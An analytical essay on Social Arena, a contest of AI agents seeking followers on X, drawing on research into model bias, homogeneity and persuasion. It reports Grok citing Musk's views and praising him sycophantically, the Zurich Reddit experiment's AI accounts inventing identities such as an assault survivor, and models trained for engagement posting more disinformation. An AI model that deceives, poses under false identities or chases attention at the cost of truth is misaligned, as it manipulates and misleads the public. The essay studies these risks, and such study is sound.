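In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. He also said that xAI removed it once people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. Arcada writes the prompt for Social Arena, so a line like this can't explain the posts there unless xAI adds hidden instructions to requests from outside developers.

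The July 2025 episode is more relevant. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes how Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts and cited his position when asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It did the same for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango. Its prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison thought the behavior was probably unintended. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and said it was also working to fix the model itself.

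A Social Arena agent faces a similar question every hour, because it has to decide what interests it and can do research first. If Grok 4.1 Fast kept any of the older model's habit, it could have picked up Musk's interests without anyone at Arcada or xAI intending it.

The third episode came in November 2025, days after xAI updated Grok to version 4.1. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok called Musk fitter than LeBron James and the greatest person in modern history. Musk said users had manipulated Grok, although many of their prompts seem to have been straightforward. xAI answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

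Larger tests support the general pattern. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. Scores run from −1, where a company's models always condemn their own company and defend the rest, to 1, where they do the opposite. A score of 0 means they treat their own company's bad news like any other company's. xAI scored 0.148, ahead of DeepSeek at 0.082, Anthropic at 0.047 and OpenAI at 0.036. Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant favoritism. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an effect in the other direction for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged a prediction about AI slightly less likely when the post containing it tagged Google.

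Finke and Casper didn't test Grok 4.1 Fast, and their results can't show whether xAI intended the bias, caused it by accident or had no part in it. The Decoder reports which topics Grok's agent posted about, but an account can post about rockets every day without admiring Elon Musk.

The agent's name may matter more than its training. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match company or model names with pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini in 94% of pairings when the system prompt correctly said it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when the prompt said it was Gemini. Arcada could run a similar test by telling Grok's model that it is Claude and Claude's that it is Grok. If the posts about Musk changed with the name, the cause would be the maker implied by that name.

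### How a persona changes in company

Chirper.ai, a platform like X where every user is an AI agent, shows what can happen to a persona over a longer period. Each agent starts with a backstory, typically a paragraph or two about its character, and remembers its earlier posts and actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzes seven million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

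The agents' posts resembled their backstories at first, but less and less over time. The similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold in a year. The same happened among the 4,805 agents that never had a backstory, so the backstories can't be the whole cause.

The backstory still mattered a lot. Hashemi and Macy trained a program to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative, and scored it out of 100 with a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The program scored 64 using the backstory alone and 69 when it also had the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbors. The study is observational, so a change in what the whole platform was discussing could explain some of the convergence.

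Social Arena's agents mostly interact with people rather than other agents, but they also read what is around them on X every hour. An agent that favored a subject in February could therefore have moved away from it by summer, even with the same model and prompt.

### Different subjects, similar voices

An agent can have its own subject and still sound like other models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical. One model's answers to the same request typically had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

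Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other anyway. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so the models' answers do show some sameness, but less than the raw figures suggest. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. The rest of the answers contained many other ideas, and changing the prompt produced more variety.

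Neither study compared the models' answers with people's, and people may also think of rivers. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wenger and Kenett that did make this comparison and found that models' answers were much more alike than people's.

Models also have verbal habits. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. One GPT-OSS model used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53%, while no other model used "plea" in more than 2%. Such habits expose a weakness in treating consistency as a sign of persona, because they would give an account a consistent voice that hardly anybody would follow it for.

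Wang and colleagues found another tendency that could make posts bland. Their models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Given two otherwise similar questions, a model would choose the uncomfortable one only about 14% of the time. An agent with this habit might also avoid the blunt opinions that make some accounts worth reading, though choosing a question isn't the same as choosing a post.

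None of this shows how readers react when they know or suspect that a model wrote a post. Jiang and colleagues had people compare model answers with other model answers, so the results can't show the effect of knowing where an answer came from. Hashemi and Macy found that text from Chirper.ai became easier to identify as AI-written over the year, but they used detection software, not readers. A reader who recognizes the style might skip a good post because of it, or follow the account out of curiosity.

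Arcada could measure this by showing the same posts to two random groups of readers and telling only one group that an AI wrote them. If the informed group followed the accounts half as often, much of the agents' difficulty would come from being known as AI. A third group could read the posts without a label and say afterwards whether they had suspected an AI wrote them, though people who dislike a post may be quicker to call it artificial.

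### Fifty followers and a million

A writer with excellent taste who posts about medieval bookbinding might have fifty followers, twenty of whom like every post. A joke account might get 100,000 views and 1,000 likes per post. The joke account has far higher totals, but the writer gets more likes per reader (40% against 1%). Her rate overstates how good her posts are, because people who seek out bookbinding are easier to please with it than strangers are. But her small following reflects how few people care about bookbinding more than it reflects her taste.

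An account that gained a million followers by insulting a different city's food every morning would have a persona that readers recognize at once. It would also need cultural fluency, because its author has to know which dish a city is proud of and how far an insult can go before people stop enjoying the argument. It's doubtful that the account would show taste, so the follower count would be a fair measure of persona and cultural fluency but a misleading measure of taste.

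AI agents on Chirper.ai that had posted something toxic at least once got more engagement on average than those that never had. The difference was small, and agents that post more have more chances to be counted as toxic. Of the toxic agents, 80% got slightly more engagement on their harmless posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones.

An agent with 76 followers could therefore have good taste, and one with a million could have none.

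### Can the public judge taste?

Arcada's best reply is that no better measure of taste exists. A rubric, a written list of criteria for a judge to apply, captures what its author values, and a model can learn to satisfy the list without becoming more interesting. If taste means choosing what people will enjoy, people have to judge it. grace77 took this position when launching Design Arena, where the company wanted only human ratings and used checks to keep bots from voting.

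Jiang and colleagues' results support part of this. The 25 people who judged each pair of answers often disagreed about which was better. AI judges matched the human ratings less well on answers that divided people, even when the overall quality was similar. One fixed standard would miss such differences. Edwin Chen, founder of Surge, which helps AI labs train their models, also doubts that rubrics and popular benchmarks will give models taste, according to Fast Company Middle East. Surge and Design Arena both have a commercial interest in the argument. ZURB's *DesignArena hit $60M ARR selling human taste back to the AI labs* puts Design Arena's sales at $60 million a year.

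The reply works better for Design Arena, whose voters see the designs they reject, than for Social Arena. Most people on X never see the posts they supposedly rejected, because X's ranking weights help decide who sees each post. Social Arena's results therefore depend on X's ranking criteria, even though Arcada doesn't use a judge's rubric.

A follower total also doesn't show the disagreement that makes human judgment valuable. An account that fifty people love and everyone else ignores has the same total as one that fifty people followed and then forgot about.

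Arcada could keep human judges without relying on X's distribution. It could recruit a few hundred readers with varied interests, give them a private feed containing all five accounts for two weeks, and let them choose which accounts to keep. Every reader would see every account, and their choices would reflect two weeks of posts rather than a single lucky post.

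## Reach, persuasion and the pressure to win attention

Views, likes and followers measure attention. They don't show whether a post has changed anything for the people who saw it.

Reach is the number of people who see a post. Engagement is their visible responses, such as likes and replies. Persuasion is a change in what somebody believes or does because of the post. A post in favor of octopus rights might reach 5,000 people and draw 40 mocking replies without changing anyone's opinion. A private message that persuades one minister not to approve an octopus farm has almost no reach but may matter a great deal.

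Social Arena uses views as a rough measure of reach and likes as a measure of engagement. It does not measure persuasion, because nobody asks readers for their opinions before and after they see a post. New followers have been persuaded to do something, but following an account takes only one tap.

### From few followers to little influence

One could argue from the low follower counts that the models have little power to influence anyone, because an account with 76 followers reaches few people and so changes few minds.

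Followers are already a poor guide to reach, since Claude's agent had fewer than 76 followers but 86,000 views. The agents probably did change few minds, though nobody checked. The argument fails when it moves from the account to the model. Roughly,

minds changed = people who pay attention × share of them who change their minds.

Either factor can make the total small, and a follower count says almost nothing about the second.

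Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make the same separation for election campaigns in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, so they counted the cost of both steps. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving of about a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign but not overwhelming. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, considers persuading people easy compared with getting their attention.

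*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that had chatbots text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who did stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign would have to text about 59,000 people to get 1,000 replies and 100 to 200 long conversations.

Tadepalli also describes OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads to real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, since nobody else was replying. Social Arena's accounts are similar in that they are unknown and post AI-written text, although the models in that report were much older.

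### Against champion debaters and canvassers

Models can be very persuasive once they have someone's attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

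| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | How far AI was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. For the coaching, they had eight more hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

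Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, more claims were associated with larger shifts in opinion, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

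In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Social Arena's Claude model, raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

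An agent posting on X has few of the advantages the AI had in this study. The researchers paid people to hold a conversation, and most stayed for several exchanges. A standard post on X can have 280 characters, or about 50 words, which leaves room for one or two claims. At that message length, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, even though it had several messages to make its case.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, also tested single written messages, which are more like posts than conversations are. Conversations with two OpenAI models shifted opinions 41% and 52% more than the messages did. The messages moved opinion by about 7 points, judging from the published differences. But participants had agreed to read them, whereas a reader on X can scroll past. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure usually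 varies much more than persuasiveness, so it can matter more for mass persuasion.

The most persuasive models don't necessarily attract the most followers either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, but Grok's agent had the most followers on X. Even Grok's follower count was low, so this is weak evidence that persuading people and attracting followers are different abilities.

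### Eight weeks of covert argument

People rarely sit down to have their minds changed, so *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. Another had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

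Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, this is equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 points aren't comparable with the shifts in Hackenburg and colleagues' table, which are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.)

The covert chatbot may have been weak because it could argue only when the policy came up, rather than because of its secrecy. Many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, whereas the open conversation focused on persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

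An agent on X can't force anyone into a conversation. It may have even less chance to argue than the covert chatbot, whose user had at least opened it. But one post can reach many people at once. If a post shifted a million readers by 1 percentage point, that would be 10,000 people. Social Arena's agents had far fewer than a million readers.

### The undisclosed comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested AI persuasion by running 34 AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView without telling users. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view.

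The accounts in an unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit posted more than 1,500 comments, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of their tactics. The system inferred a user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics from past posts and tailored its replies to match. It also invented identities for the accounts. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account posed as a trauma counselor, another as a survivor of sexual assault, and a third as a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement.

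According to a draft of the findings described by iAfrica, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by deltas. The researchers also wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

The comparison is weaker than those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A delta shows only that someone said their view had changed. The human commenters chose which posts to answer, so they weren't a randomly assigned comparison group. The researchers also discarded posts that users later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061 posts. The invented life stories may also have made the comments more persuasive, since readers tend to give weight to a survivor's experience.

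The forum also removed most of the difficulty a new account has in getting attention on X. Each post came from someone who had just asked for counterarguments and who, under the forum's rules, had to respond to them within three hours, so an account needed no followers to be heard. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content, so the accounts did not run unattended.

The team told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the community in April. Moderators and users objected to the hidden automation, the false identities and the profiling of people who had not given informed consent. The team had falsely told the AI in its instructions that the users had consented. Reddit banned the accounts, and its top lawyer, Ben Lee, condemned the project as immoral and unlawful.

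The researchers replied that the study explored a real threat and had the approval of the university's ethics committee. "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks," they said, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The university stood by its approval but said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

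The defense has some merit, because people who know they are in a test of AI persuasion may read more warily. Hackenburg and colleagues found a compromise in which participants consented to the study but didn't know whether their partner was an AI. This works less well for studying influence on people who haven't agreed to be in a study. Even so, the Zurich team could have tested its models' arguments without having a model pose as an assault survivor.

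### How performance figures can steer an agent

The Zurich team set out to change people's minds, whereas Arcada only wants its agents to find an audience. According to The Decoder, Arcada doesn't tell them to chase viral content. Arcada also says that it engineers "evolutionary pressure" for AI to become autonomous. Both can be true, because selection can favor a behavior without anyone instructing the agents to do it.

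An agent that can see how readers respond to each of its posts has a reason to repeat what worked, even without any training.

Suppose that an agent writes calm and provocative posts, and each day adjusts the mix in proportion to the engagement that each style received in total. If *p* is the share of provocative posts, then

next day's *p* = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*),

where *a* is the average engagement of a provocative post and *b* that of a calm one. This is a simple form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how successful traits spread through a population. If the agent starts with an even mix and provocative posts get 50% more engagement, their share rises to 60% after one update, 69% after two and 94% after seven. Nobody has told the agent to be provocative.

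A real agent would follow its figures less mechanically. A few lucky posts could mislead it, and its developer may have trained it to avoid provocation. The topics reported in February don't suggest that the models were rushing toward outrage.

The companies that make the models could also come under this pressure. If a public ranking matters to their customers, they have a reason to train the next model to rank higher, and that training would also change how the model behaves outside X. There is no sign that anyone trains models on Social Arena's results, but the posts are public and their likes could serve as a training signal. *Into the mist*, by Jack Clark of Anthropic, similarly asks what happens when somebody selects the most productive discussions on Moltbook and turns the site into a training environment for future models.

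### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences. Moloch, in the essay behind the title, stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks: sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The social media task worked as follows:

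1. The model read a news article and wrote competing posts about it.
2. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini but with different biographies, commented on the posts and chose the one they preferred.
3. El and Zou trained the model to produce more posts like the majority's choice. In another version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.
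4. The trained model then competed with its untrained version on 1,024 new articles, and GPT-4o checked the posts for false information.

The models had instructions to stay truthful. In the table, a win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the simulated readers had only demographic profiles, such as age, income and education.

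| Model and training | Win rate against untrained version | Posts with disinformation, before and after training | Change in disinformation with demographic readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred posts only | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | −11.9% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +77.4% |
| Llama, preferred posts only | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | −25.1% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −3.4% |

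The second row shows El and Zou's best-known result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. Posts with false information rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. In one example, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The share of that model's posts that encouraged harmful behavior also rose, from 1.60% to 1.86%.

Llama, however, won over more readers while producing less disinformation. With the demographic readers, disinformation fell in three of the four cases. El and Zou's conclusion that competition "consistently erodes alignment" is therefore too strong for social media posts. It has better support in the other two tasks, where misleading sales claims and populist election rhetoric increased for both models and both kinds of reader, although some increases were small.

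Engagement here also means that simulated readers chose one post over another, not that anyone liked a post or followed an account. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices. They acknowledge that real users may know enough to recognize a fabrication and penalize it.

They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task. They report no similar restriction on training a model to attract attention on social media.

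Arcada could check whether its own competition has a similar effect by publishing each agent's rate of false posts next to its follower count. If an agent's rate rose as much as Qwen's did with text feedback, a month of hourly posts (720) would contain about 34 false ones instead of 12. That difference would be hard to attribute to chance, so comparing the month before the change with the month after would be enough to detect it.

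### Public measurement or practice for automated audiences

The best argument for Social Arena is that persuasion experiments skip the stage where most real attempts fail, which is getting people's attention. When researchers pay people to read an argument, they can't tell whether those people would have read it otherwise, and finding out requires posting in public. It seems better for a named company to publish the results while the accounts are tiny than for the first evidence of success to come from a covert influence operation. If a later model reached 100,000 followers in a month under the same conditions, the early standings would show how much had changed.

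The obvious objection to Social Arena is that people on X supply the scores without having agreed to take part. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people in a scientific study provide a service and must be told about potential risks, even low ones.

Social Arena seems much less troubling than the Zurich experiment. Arcada runs it openly, and there are no reports of invented trauma or of profiling individual readers. Companies also routinely count likes without anyone regarding their customers as research subjects. But someone who comes across a post in a feed doesn't learn about the test from a public website. A clear label on the account, which X's rules call for, would at least let people decide whether to follow a bot, though X would already have counted their view.

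Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. This weakens any argument that the test has to be covert to work, but it also means that disclosure alone may do little to protect readers from manipulation.

Consent wouldn't answer the other main objection, that the competition gives companies practice in building audiences automatically. A system that learned to attract followers with posts about animals could do the same for a political campaign or a cryptocurrency fraud. An account with 76 followers offers little technique to copy. If the agents improved, both the risk and the value of measuring them would grow.

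Arcada could set limits before that happens. For example, it could stop accounts from posting once they passed 10,000 followers, and keep the agents away from elections and medical advice. It could also withhold the prompts and strategies of successful accounts, but that would make it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the success came from the model.
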